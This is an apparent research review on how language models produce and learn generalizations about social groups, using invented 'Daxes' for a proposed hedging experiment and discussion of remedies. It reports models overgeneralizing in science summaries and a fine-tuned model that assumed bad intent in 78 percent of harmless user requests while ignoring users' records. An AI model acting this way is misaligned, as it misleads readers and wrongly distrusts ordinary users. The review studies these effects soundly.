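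These figures show that co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of generics. Yahia and colleagues found that models' stereotypes follow the co-occurrence of group and trait words in pretraining text. If the sentences in GeniL are typical, only about 1 in 17 such co-occurrences makes a general claim about the group. That share varies widely from one group or trait to another, so dividing every count by 17 wouldn't correct the measure.

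Davani and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect generalizations, with an overall PR-AUC of 58.7. PR-AUC averages precision, the share of flagged sentences that generalize, over all levels of recall, the share of generalizing sentences that the classifier flags. It covers all levels because a stricter classifier usually gains precision but loses recall. A perfect classifier would score 100, and random guessing would score about 6 on text in which 6 percent of sentences generalize.

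The classifiers are therefore much better than chance but still make many mistakes. Generalizations are harder to find reliably when they are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of generalizations and wrongly flags only 5 percent of other sentences. If 60 of 1,000 sentences were generalizations, it would correctly flag 48 sentences and wrongly flag 47, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

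### Answers to questions about countries

*Not What, But How* examines what chatbots write when people ask ordinary questions. The questions are roughly 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit forums on seven countries: India, China, the Philippines, the United States, South Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three small open models answered each post, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer contained a generalization about a cultural group.

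The framework's three criteria are a group term, an enduring trait and a generalizing grammatical form. The form can be a bare plural ("Koreans"), a singular with "a" or "the" ("a Korean", "the Korean"), or a sentence with a frequency adverb. Under the instructions, the judge should ignore claims about "some" or "many" members, count exaggerations such as "always", and count a generalization even if the answer also contains a disclaimer. One generalizing sentence is enough to flag the whole answer.

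None of the three models generalized in more than about 15 percent of its answers. Ministral 3 14B did so most often, followed by Gemma 3 12B and then Llama 3.1 8B. This order held in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered the three most common topics for each country. The exceptions were Korean food, where Gemma generalized least, and technology in Turkey, where the models didn't differ significantly.

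The low rates are partly due to the questions. Some of the forums are about Indian taxes or skincare, and an answer about a tax form needn't mention Indians as a group. The rate among answers that discuss a group could be much higher. Developers may also have trained the models to hedge claims about groups. It is unclear whether people generalize less, because the researchers didn't score Reddit users' replies to the same posts.

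The ranking of the models is also less certain than its consistency suggests. A longer answer has more sentences that could trigger a flag, so a wordy model may rank higher for that reason alone. Two people checked the judge on 150 answers, but they saw its verdict before deciding whether it was correct, which may have influenced them. All 150 answers came from Llama, so the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on the other two models' answers. The judge also has no separate label for an answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it, while GeniL would distinguish such an answer from one that promotes the stereotype.

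### Essays

Essays allow a direct comparison between models and people, although the available evidence is about generic writing on any subject, not about groups in particular. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored some 61,600 argumentative essays by American school students and language models. A classifier gave each clause one of 17 labels, and each label had one of three weights:

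- **1** for a general statement about a kind, such as "Littering and uncleanliness are persistent issues in school premises"
- **0.5** for a clause that has a general subject but describes, for example, a completed event, such as "Many schools started online classes due to emergencies"
- **0** for a clause about a particular person, thing or event, and for questions and commands

The genericity score of a text is

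S = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of clauses with label i and wᵢ is the weight of that label. If half the clauses in an essay have a weight of 1 and another fifth have a weight of 0.5, the essay scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Scores for the students' essays peaked between 0.5 and 0.6, and scores for the models' essays between 0.7 and 0.8. The students' age doesn't explain the gap, because essays by adults in the magazine *Aeon* also peaked between 0.5 and 0.6. Scores for recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2, were further from the human scores than those for the old model Flan-T5. The exception was Apertus, a recent model with open training data, which wrote more like people.

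Six people also rated how generic some of the texts were. Their ratings agreed moderately with the score (Kendall's tau of 0.41). This means that, leaving ties aside, the ratings and the score ranked about 70 percent of pairs of texts in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The ratings and the score agreed better on which texts were the most generic.

A high score means that a text is mostly about kinds of things and rarely about particular cases, even if its statements aren't generics in the strict sense. For example, the score gives full weight to "Many schools throughout the world offer distance learning as an option", which is a quantified statement because of the word "many". The human raters answered a similarly broad question, about whether a text was detailed and concrete or could apply to many situations or people.

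Part of the gap may arise because models, unlike students, have no personal experience to draw on. A student arguing against a school rule, for example, can describe what happened to a friend. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for personal experience tended to produce less generic essays, although other changes in wording, such as "explain why", made no significant difference.

Fomsgaard and colleagues also found that the earlier ChatGPT models often elaborated on one general statement with another. In one essay, ChatGPT wrote that community service requires certain skills, then that those skills could offer students opportunities. People more often elaborated by naming a place or recounting an experience. An essay about Daxes in ChatGPT's manner might explain that Daxes distrust the courts and that this distrust makes them evasive, without describing any particular Dax. Fomsgaard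 and colleagues suspect that such essays seem informative and are therefore more persuasive, but they didn't test this on readers.

### Summaries that leave out the limits

A summary shouldn't claim more than its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten prominent models overgeneralize when they summarize scientific texts. A model can do this simply by omitting details that restrict a finding, such as who took part in the study.

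Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports on 4,900 summaries and describes the chatbots as five times more likely to oversimplify. The underlying figure, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, and odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20 percent of the human summaries overgeneralized, their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would then be 4.85 × 0.25 ≈ 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of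 1.21/2.21, or 55 percent, less than three times the human rate. "Five times more likely" would be about right only if people rarely overgeneralized in their summaries.

According to Live Science, the chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. A request for accuracy doesn't specify that the summary should keep the sample size or the country, which could explain why it didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten models are from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

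*Generics in science communication* reports that models such as ChatGPT frequently use generics when they summarize scientific texts. The study concerns science in general, but in a summary of research on a social group, a generic would turn a finding about some members into a claim about the group. For example, if a report states that 12 of 40 Daxes audited in one market had cheated, a summary that omits the market, the audit and the numbers would read "Daxes cheat".

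### Stories in which everyone is alike

Text can make a group seem uniform without making any general statements about it. If every story about a Dax portrays them as a charming swindler, readers may conclude that Daxes are all alike, even though each story is about one person.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for this kind of sameness in ChatGPT. They asked the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. There were 13 formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, and 500 texts for each combination of format and group, or 52,000 in all. Another model, BERT, converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and structure. The researchers then compared every pair of texts written for the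 same prompt:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.037, and there was none between White women and White men. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans in about 60 percent of cases. For women and men, the figure would be about 51 percent.

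The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and praise a man who inspires others to overcome it. The portrayal isn't insulting, and one such story might be welcome, but 500 stories that keep returning to prejudice leave little room for a Black man with an ordinary problem, such as being bored at work.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so its results don't show how large the effect is in current chatbots. But the same theme has appeared in later models. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) read 720 texts by two larger open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and noticed that "resilience to hardship" kept recurring in descriptions of marginalized groups. They didn't measure whether those descriptions were more alike than descriptions of other groups. Models may also make people seem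 too alike whatever their group, as GPT-4o mini did in Zhao and colleagues' test with ambiguous images.

### Writing in someone else's voice

Sommerauer and colleagues tested whether a model describes a group differently when it writes as a member of that group, or as a conservative or a socialist. They used a measure from research on human stereotyping. People tend to use more abstract language for behaviour they expect. Someone who thinks Daxes are dishonest might say that a Dax trader "is a cheat", but that a Fep trader who did the same thing "gave me the wrong change". The first description is about character and suggests that the cheating will happen again, while the second is about one event.

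The researchers collected stereotypes from a Reddit thread in which people named one that was true of themselves. They gave six open models a group paired with the stereotyped trait, its negation or an unrelated trait. For example, a German was described as always on time, not always on time or hating mice. The models wrote a short text about each, either as a normal assistant or as one of 11 personas defined by politics or generation. If models write as people do, their descriptions should be most abstract when the trait fits the stereotype.

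The texts were about equally abstract in all three cases. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), the words in the assistant's texts averaged 3.06 for the Llama models and 2.92 for the Qwen models, with small differences between the three kinds of trait. Personas changed the wording and some of the content but hardly affected how abstract the language was. For example, a model writing as a millennial described millennials no more concretely than one writing as a baby boomer.

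Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts convey stereotypes because their language is abstract, but the results seem to fit a general habit of abstract writing better, similar to what Fomsgaard and colleagues found in essays. When people stereotype, they describe expected traits more abstractly than unexpected ones. These models wrote just as abstractly about Germans who hate mice, a trait people don't expect of Germans. The Reddit comments were somewhat more concrete, with a score of 3.35, but the comparison is loose because they were mostly a sentence or two in which people described themselves, while the models wrote longer descriptions of other people.

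### Is a written generic evidence of belief?

Someone who writes "Daxes cheat" may think that 30 percent of Daxes cheat, or that 90 percent do. This generic statement is also only two words long, while "12 of the 40 Daxes audited in one market cheated" is ten. A model could therefore write the generic to save space and still give a moderate estimate when asked how many Daxes cheat.

Models' general statements about groups sometimes seem to differ from their other answers. Sommerauer and colleagues also had their models fill in blanks, as in "I am ___ and I am always on time". The models supplied the expected group at most about a tenth of the time, yet their texts about the same groups were abstract throughout. The low rate is weak evidence that the models lack the stereotypes, since a model could reasonably fill the blank with "organized" or "a teacher". But the results show that one can't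 infer how strong an association is from how abstractly a model writes. Similarly, the models that rejected "engineers are male" in Abassy and colleagues' tests agreed that most engineers are male, so a model that avoids a generic may still give a high estimate.

Neither *Not What, But How* nor Fomsgaard and colleagues asked the models for estimates to compare with what the models had written. Researchers could make this comparison with the Dax audit. They would ask a model to summarize the audit in five words and again with no length limit, then show it the audit in a fresh conversation and ask how many Daxes in 100 cheat.

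| "Daxes cheat" in the short summary | "Daxes cheat" in the long summary | Estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | About 30 | The model was saving space |
| Yes | Yes | About 30 | The model writes generics out of habit |
| Yes | Yes | Well above 30 | The model overestimates how many Daxes cheat |
| No | No | Well above 30 | The model overestimates but doesn't write generics |

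The last row illustrates that an audit of wording can miss a belief. With a real group, a high estimate might come from pretraining rather than the document, so researchers would also need the model's estimate from before it read the document. As in any other test of belief, they would need to ask several differently worded questions.

Even a generic written only to save space can mislead its next reader. The model that wrote it had the audit and could still answer "30 percent", but a reader who gets only the summary can't recover that figure. In Tessler and Goodman's account of how listeners interpret generics, the traveller who heard that Daxes cheat arrived at an average estimate of 60 percent. The next reader may also be a language model, if one agent passes its notes to another or the summary ends up in training text. That model could then acquire from the summary an exaggerated belief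 about Daxes that the first model didn't hold.

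## Does hedged training text change what a model says?

If the summary had read "some Daxes cheat", the next model might have learned something milder. But no published experiment appears to have trained models on generic and hedged versions of the same claims about groups and compared what they then believe. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how models represent hedges, how they interpret hedges in a prompt, and what they learn from text that names its sources or carries a warning.

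### Four kinds of hedge

| Hedge | Example | What should change if the model learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Some Daxes cheat | Its estimate of how many Daxes cheat, and whether it expects the next one to |
| Frequency adverb | Daxes often cheat | How regularly it expects cheating |
| Attribution | A 2019 survey found that Daxes cheat | How far its confidence depends on the survey |
| Structural cause | Daxes cheat because the law barred them from honest trades | Whether it expects the cheating to continue without the law |

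A model might instead keep only the link between the group and the trait. All four sentences would then have the same effect as "Daxes cheat" and make the model more likely to mention cheating whenever a Dax comes up.

"Often" is ambiguous. It could mean that half of all Daxes cheat in every game, or that every Dax cheats in half of their games. To find out which meaning a model has learned, one could tell it that a Dax cheated in one game and ask how likely that player is to cheat in the next. The probability is one under the first meaning and one half under the second.

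The weight an attribution deserves depends on the source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that cheating is common among Daxes, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a survey is four times as likely to report widespread cheating when it exists as when it doesn't, such a report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the source is a pamphleteer who would print the claim either way, the reader's estimate should stay at 20 percent.

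A structural cause shouldn't lower the estimate of how many Daxes cheat, and it might even raise it, since the law applies to every Dax. A model that learned this hedge perfectly could look worse on a test of prevalence and better on a test of inborn cause. The usual adoption question could also mislead here, because the law might still bar a Dax child who grew up with Feps. A better question would be about Daxes in a country that never had the law.

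### How models represent hedges

The more similarly a model represents "Daxes are" and "some Daxes are", the more its training on the first phrase carries over to the second. Research on sentence embeddings gives a rough idea of that similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence, and search systems use embeddings to find text with a similar meaning.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compares the embedding of a statement that Alice is an administrator with those of several variants, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An equally confident paraphrase scored 0.90. Versions with "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.92, and a version attributed to a source scored 0.95, so these hedges changed the embedding less than ordinary rewording did. Even a denial scored 0.78. A simple classifier could still tell the hedged embeddings from the confident ones every time,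 so the embeddings do contain information about hedging.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, tried to make an embedding model better at distinguishing negation from hedging. Before training, the model placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). They had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained the model to move the negated versions away from the originals and the hedged versions toward them. The similarity to the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

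This is good training for negation but may be bad training for hedges. It teaches the model that "I will probably go to school" means much the same as "I will go to school", which would also move "Daxes probably cheat" toward "Daxes cheat". Truong and colleagues acknowledge that none of their benchmarks explicitly measures hedging. To make the model better at distinguishing hedged statements from unhedged ones, one would have to train it to place the hedged version somewhere between the original and the denial. Both studies also concern embedding models, which don't write text, and neither tested generalizations about groups.

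### Hedges in a prompt

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto's *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), an early study of hedges in prompts, added expressions of certainty and uncertainty to trivia questions and found that models had trouble interpreting them. According to research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models translate words such as "likely" into probabilities much as people do, but they choose a higher probability when they already believe the statement. If this also happens with groups, a model that already believes Daxes are less honest than Feps would assign a higher probability to "Daxes are likely to cheat" than to the same sentence about Feps.

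Models can also lose track of attributions. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests whether models can confirm what a user has said they believe. If a user says "I believe Daxes have six fingers," the model should confirm that the user believes this, even if the claim is false. Models often checked the claim instead, and they attended more to it when they made this mistake. A single instruction raised their accuracy, so they could make the distinction but didn't always do so unprompted. Instructions were not enough in *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark in which models had to summarize two sources and ignore the unreliable one. No model fully kept the unreliable source from influencing its summary.

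A model might also understand a hedge perfectly well in a prompt and still not learn from it in training.

### Warnings and sources in training text

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each of their invented documents, stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A longer warning that pointed out which parts were false had much the same result. Yet when asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

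The result gives reason to doubt that attributions change what a model says, especially when a chapter begins "according to the pamphleteers" and then continues with bare generics. It gives less reason to doubt that quantifiers do, because the warning was outside the sentences that made the false claims, while "some" is part of the claim itself.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked, but it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing. However, nothing in the documents indicated that one source was more reliable than another, and other experiments suggest that models can learn to favor the more reliable source when the training text shows which one it is. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes models that were trained on claims about chatbots from two fictional news sources, along with examples of how the chatbots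 really behaved. The models learned to give the answers of whichever source matched the examples more often, even when that source was right only 75 percent of the time.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this learning can affect how a model treats new claims. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did. When they then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions and answers about them, it learned more from the definitions with the first tag.

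The difference was small, though, and the model had also absorbed some of the unreliable definitions in the first stage. In one test, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. Ordinary text is also less helpful than the text they used. To learn that pamphlets about Daxes are unreliable, a model would need text that shows how Daxes really behave, and such text is scarce for many stereotyped traits.

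*Learn2Discern*, a benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), distinguishes models that misjudge a source's reliability from models that judge it correctly but don't use that judgement. The model that recognized the false documents and believed them anyway failed in the second way. More information about which sources are good wouldn't help such a model.

### When only the wording changes

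The experiment with the most similar method concerns the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police announced legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of a model on passages that combined either number with either wording, then asked the copies about the fires.

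| Training passages | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arrests for arson | 7 of 12 |
| 183 people, arrests for arson | 8 of 12 |

In this experiment, the models learned the difference between cautious and careless wording, and the size of the number hardly mattered. This is some evidence that hedging can work. However, a charge and an arrest are different events, so the passages differed in what they claimed as well as in how cautiously they were worded. The experiment also used only one model, with three seeds per condition.

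In a related test, Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on the misleading posts themselves. As training went on, the number of replies saying that exactly 183 people were charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. But the models still tended to give far too high a number, as did many models that had not been trained on the posts. If exact figures about groups are lost in the same way, a model trained on "12 of 40 Daxes cheated" could later reproduce only the claim that Daxes cheat. A model might retain "some" longer than a figure, since it contains less detail, but nobody has compared the two.

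The closest experiment in subject matter is about a real group of people, the users of AI chatbots. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of a model on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets described the same tasks and settings but gave users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, and the other copies did so for at most 2 percent. It judged ambiguous requests equally suspicious whether the user's earlier requests had been well-meaning or exploitative.

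The documents claimed only that exploitation was the predominant motive, which is closer to "most users" than to "all users". So a claim about a majority was enough to make the model distrust individuals and disregard evidence about them. The documents also changed the model's general beliefs when they made up only 1 percent of the training text. The model then endorsed the claim about exploitative users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone.

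But Kumar and colleagues varied the motive and kept the wording equally confident. They even told the model that wrote the documents not to hedge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a description of a group to its members, but not whether hedged wording such as "some users" would have prevented this.

### Teaching a model to hedge

Training a model to write hedges differs from training it on hedged claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each question, adds hedges that match the model's confidence, and fine-tunes the model on the results. The method is designed to preserve the model's beliefs about the content. A model that overestimates how many Daxes cheat would learn to say "probably" but would still overestimate the number.

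The hedge can still help readers decide whether to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96 percent of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 64 percent with "I'm fairly certain it's", and 4 percent with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But a model that selects job applicants may never write a sentence that needs a hedge.

### Raising models on controlled text

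Researchers could test how hedged text affects a model's beliefs through controlled rearing, which means training models from scratch on versions of a text that differ in one chosen respect. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) used this method in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* to study how learners avoid errors such as "Mom laughed the baby". According to one theory, each "Mom made the baby laugh" counts as evidence against the error, because the speaker could have used the shorter form and didn't. According to another, every use of "laugh" counts, including "the baby laughed". These theories are hard to separate in children because the first kind of evidence is part of the second, and nobody can control everything a child hears.

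Wang and colleagues trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For "laugh", they removed all 99 sentences like "made the baby laugh" from one version of the text and 99 other uses of the verb from another. They did the same for five more verbs and trained five models with different random seeds on each version, for a total of 60 models. They had first checked that a model trained on the full text preferred the correct form.

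They measured only how improbable the error was under the models, and the error appeared in neither version of the training text. Comparing its probability with that of the correct form would have been misleading, because removing the correct form from the training text directly lowers that form's probability.

The first theory failed for individual verbs. Removing the "made the baby laugh" sentences generally made the error less likely, not more likely as predicted. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that the two patterns go together from verbs like "boil", which allow both "Dad boiled the water" and "Dad made the water boil". They found a weak effect in the predicted direction only when they removed the pattern for all verbs at once.

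Something similar could happen with hedges. A person who hears "some Daxes cheat" may reason that the speaker would have said "Daxes cheat" if that were true. A model might instead learn from thousands of other topics that "some" sentences and generics tend to appear together, so that each "some Daxes cheat" in its training text makes it more likely to say "Daxes cheat". This is only a possibility, because the verb study covers one grammatical pattern in small models, but a test of hedging should be able to detect it.

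### An experiment on hedging

The experiment would use invented peoples and one set of documents in several versions. Kumar and colleagues made their matched documents by having a model write a shared outline with one slot for the motive, then fill that slot differently in each version. Here the slot would hold the sentence about Daxes: a generic, a "most" or "some" sentence, or one of the other hedges. A control version would mention Daxes and cheating equally often but never connect them. The names of other people in the documents would also need checking for repetition, because one invented person appeared in more than half of the documents in a pilot run by Kumar and colleagues.

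Every version except the control should mention Daxes and cheating together the same number of times and the same distance apart. The structural version adds a mention of the law, so it should also be compared with a version that has a similar clause about the law but doesn't use it to explain the cheating, such as "Daxes, whom the law barred from owning boats, cheat."

"Some Daxes cheat" also makes a weaker claim than the generic, so half of the document sets should include the audit in which 12 of 40 Daxes cheated. Any difference between the hedged and generic versions in that half then comes from the wording.

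Researchers should hedge only the sentences about Daxes in some runs and the sentences about every group in others, because the verb study got different results at those two levels. The comparison is also useful because rewriting the text about one group takes much less work than rewriting a whole collection.

Researchers need both training from scratch and fine-tuning. Training from scratch gives full control, but a small model may not distinguish "some" from "all", so researchers would first have to test it on familiar things such as dogs. Fine-tuning starts with a large model that already distinguishes them, but that model may also have learned to avoid stereotypes in its answers. Fine-tuning is affordable. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs typically began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and generating 40,000 cost them about $80.

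The number of seeds determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. If estimates from models that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of s, and each version has n seeds, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

standard error = s √(2/n)

With s = 5 percentage points and five seeds per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 3.2 points, so a true difference of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 20 seeds, the standard error is 1.6 points. Giving each version the same set of starting parameters and the same document order should reduce it further.

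The tests would cover prevalence, projection to a new Dax and inborn cause, with the same questions about Feps for comparison. Researchers should ask each question in bare and hedged wording, such as "Do Daxes cheat?" and "Do some Daxes cheat?", and include situations that resemble none of the training sentences. For the attributed version, they could also tell the model that the survey was a forgery and see whether its estimate falls. The main hypotheses predict different results:

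| Hypothesis | Prevalence and projection | Inborn cause | Bare and hedged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the hedge | Lower after "some" than after "most" | Lowest after the structural cause | Answers fit one consistent belief |
| The model keeps only the link | Equal after every wording, and above the control | Equal after every wording | Hedges in the questions make little difference |
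| The generic form suggests an inborn nature | Similar after the generic and "most" | Higher after the generic than after "most" | Answers fit one consistent belief |
| The model learns only the phrasing | Close to the control | Close to the control | Strong answers only to questions worded like the training text |

The first and third hypotheses can both be true, since a model could learn what "some" means and also infer from generics that a group has an inborn nature. Testing the third also requires comparing generics with statements that use "most". That comparison has produced conflicting results in people, but researchers can repeat it with models as often as they like.

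Small models trained from scratch might learn only the link between Daxes and a trait, while large fine-tuned models also learn the hedge. Either size or timing could explain this, because the large models would have learned what "some" means before being trained on the Dax documents. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the small models on ordinary text first and adding the Dax documents at the end. If the small models then learned the hedge, timing would matter as well as wording, and a hedge might not help if it appears in training before the model has learned what hedges mean.

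## Which remedies reduce overgeneralization, and at what cost?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence about which remedies would make a model overgeneralize less is only indirect. Developers can change the text the model learns from, train the model further, or control what it writes.

### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy is to delete generics about people before training, which requires finding them. The hypothetical classifier from earlier would miss a fifth of the generalizations, and nearly half of the sentences it deleted would not be generalizations. Those it missed could matter, since Kumar and colleagues changed a model's beliefs with documents that made up only 1 percent of the training text, although each of those documents was devoted to the claim being taught.

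Current language models may not be much better filters. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had six leading models search 50 news articles for nine kinds of passage that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, including stereotyping. The models came close to human agreement on which kinds an article contained but were poor at locating the passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.22, while two trained annotators scored 0.50 against each other. The models often reacted to surface features. For example, they found undue appeals to authority in 30 articles on average, while the final human labels had 19. The models didn't clearly overreport stereotyping, but the two annotators' agreement on stereotyping passages was only 0.46, so filters built on their separate judgments would delete different sentences.

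Even a perfect filter for generics would leave most of the other text that links groups with traits. Saul points out that crime reports tend to mention a criminal's race when the criminal is Black but not when the criminal is white. Readers can learn to associate Black people with crime from such reports without seeing a generic, and so could a model. The filter would also delete true generics such as "Black people face discrimination", along with sentences that mention a stereotype to reject it.

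Rewriting keeps the sentence but adds a hedge, which a model may or may not learn. The rewriter often has to guess which hedge is accurate, because choosing between "some Daxes cheat" and "most Daxes cheat" requires knowing how many do. If the original "Daxes cheat" comes from a hostile pamphlet, "some" also makes the pamphleteer seem more moderate than he was.

Hedging doesn't suit generics that state a rule, such as "boys don't cry". *What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) calls these normative generics. Changing the sentence to "most boys don't cry" would replace the rule with a statistical claim that is probably false.

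Another kind of rewriting replaces the group's name with a description, such as "people who are craguils". In the test on Mistral-7B, this did little to reduce negative stereotypes about invented groups. Saul expects any benefit to be temporary, because people soon use the description as a label. For example, "special needs" began as a careful alternative to older terms, and people now speak of "special needs children".

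A third way to change the text is to add counterexamples, such as stories about honest Daxes. These may work better on models than on people, who can dismiss an honest Dax as an exception. In Meinke and Evans's experiment, individual examples usually influenced a model more than general statements did.

Suppose the training text contains n stories about Dax traders and a share s of them are about cheats. To reduce that share to t, a developer would have to add

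x = n (s/t − 1)

stories about honest ones. With 100 stories, 60 of them about cheats, it would take 100 more to reach 30 percent and 1,100 more to reach 5 percent. Generating the stories is cheap. Choosing t is harder, because nobody has measured the true share for most stereotyped traits. Adding too few stories leaves the exaggeration in place, and adding too many creates a false belief in the other direction. The wording also needs care, since "although he was a Dax, he returned the purse" is a story about an honest Dax that repeats the stereotype.

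### Training the model further

Instruction tuning can reward a model for treating groups evenly, and debiasing trains it against particular biases. Either could fail for groups that the developers didn't think of. Yahia and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning hardly changed the overall stereotype scores of the small models they examined. The benefits of tuning didn't seem to extend to invented groups in Mistral-7B. Apsel and Jones (2026) found that reasoning lowered some models' scores for social stereotypes but not for other word associations.

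This suggests that models learn to be careful about particular topics, not to generalize less. But these studies used different models and measures, and none tested this directly by training a model to avoid stereotypes about one set of groups and then evaluating it on another.

Resnik (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Because They Are LLMs*, argues that bias is a consequence of how language models work. His preliminary definition is neutral about whether bias is bad. A system is more biased the less its behaviour on an input differs from its prior disposition. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a question with two possible answers, if q is the probability of one answer before the evidence and p is its probability afterwards, the divergence is

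D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose a model estimates a 60 percent chance that Mira, a Dax, will keep a wallet she finds, then learns that she returned the last three she found. If the model lowers its estimate to 10 percent, D is about 0.79 bits. If it stays at 60 percent, D is zero, and its bias is infinite by this definition. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained to distrust users behaved much like this when it ignored users' records.

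The definition suggests training a model to pay more attention to evidence about individuals instead of trying to remove every expectation about groups. This would help Mira, but not a Dax about whom the model knows nothing else. A large D isn't always good, because a model would also get one if it changed its estimate in response to irrelevant information, such as the weather. Leidinger and colleagues found that irrelevant examples often change models' judgments of generics.

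### Prompts and replies to stereotypes

Prompts are the easiest remedy to apply, but general requests have worked poorly. Asking for accuracy made chatbots' summaries of research more likely to overgeneralize, and the personas that Sommerauer and colleagues tried hardly changed how abstractly models described people. An instruction to keep the sample size, place and comparison group in the summary might work better because the model wouldn't have to infer what "accurate" requires.

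More research has addressed a related task, which is writing replies to other people's stereotypes. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, built a system that generates five kinds of reply. Each begins by pointing out that the claim is a generalization about the group. For "Daxes cheat", the rest would look like this:

| Kind of reply | Example |
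|---|---|
| Individual exceptions | The following Daxes do not cheat: Mira, Oren and Tal |
| Exceptions by subgroup | The following Daxes do not cheat: Dax judges, Dax nurses and Dax teachers |
| Another group | Feps can also cheat |
| People in general | Lots of people cheat |
| Tolerance | All groups of people deserve tolerance |

The researchers collected 227 offensive posts about 25 groups, each with the stereotype it implied. They asked crowdworkers to imagine being content moderators and choose the best and second-best reply. Some workers saw only the post, some only the stereotype, and some both. Replies about people in general were the most popular, and replies that listed exceptions were the least popular. The appeal to tolerance was the second most common first choice, although it doesn't address the particular stereotype.

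Many of the listed exceptions were wrong. For example, the system offered Michael Jackson as an Ethiopian who isn't dirty. But exceptions were unpopular even among replies that workers hadn't marked as incorrect. Workers who agreed with the stereotype were even less likely to choose exceptions and more likely to choose "lots of people". This is consistent with older findings that people treat someone who doesn't fit a stereotype as a special case.

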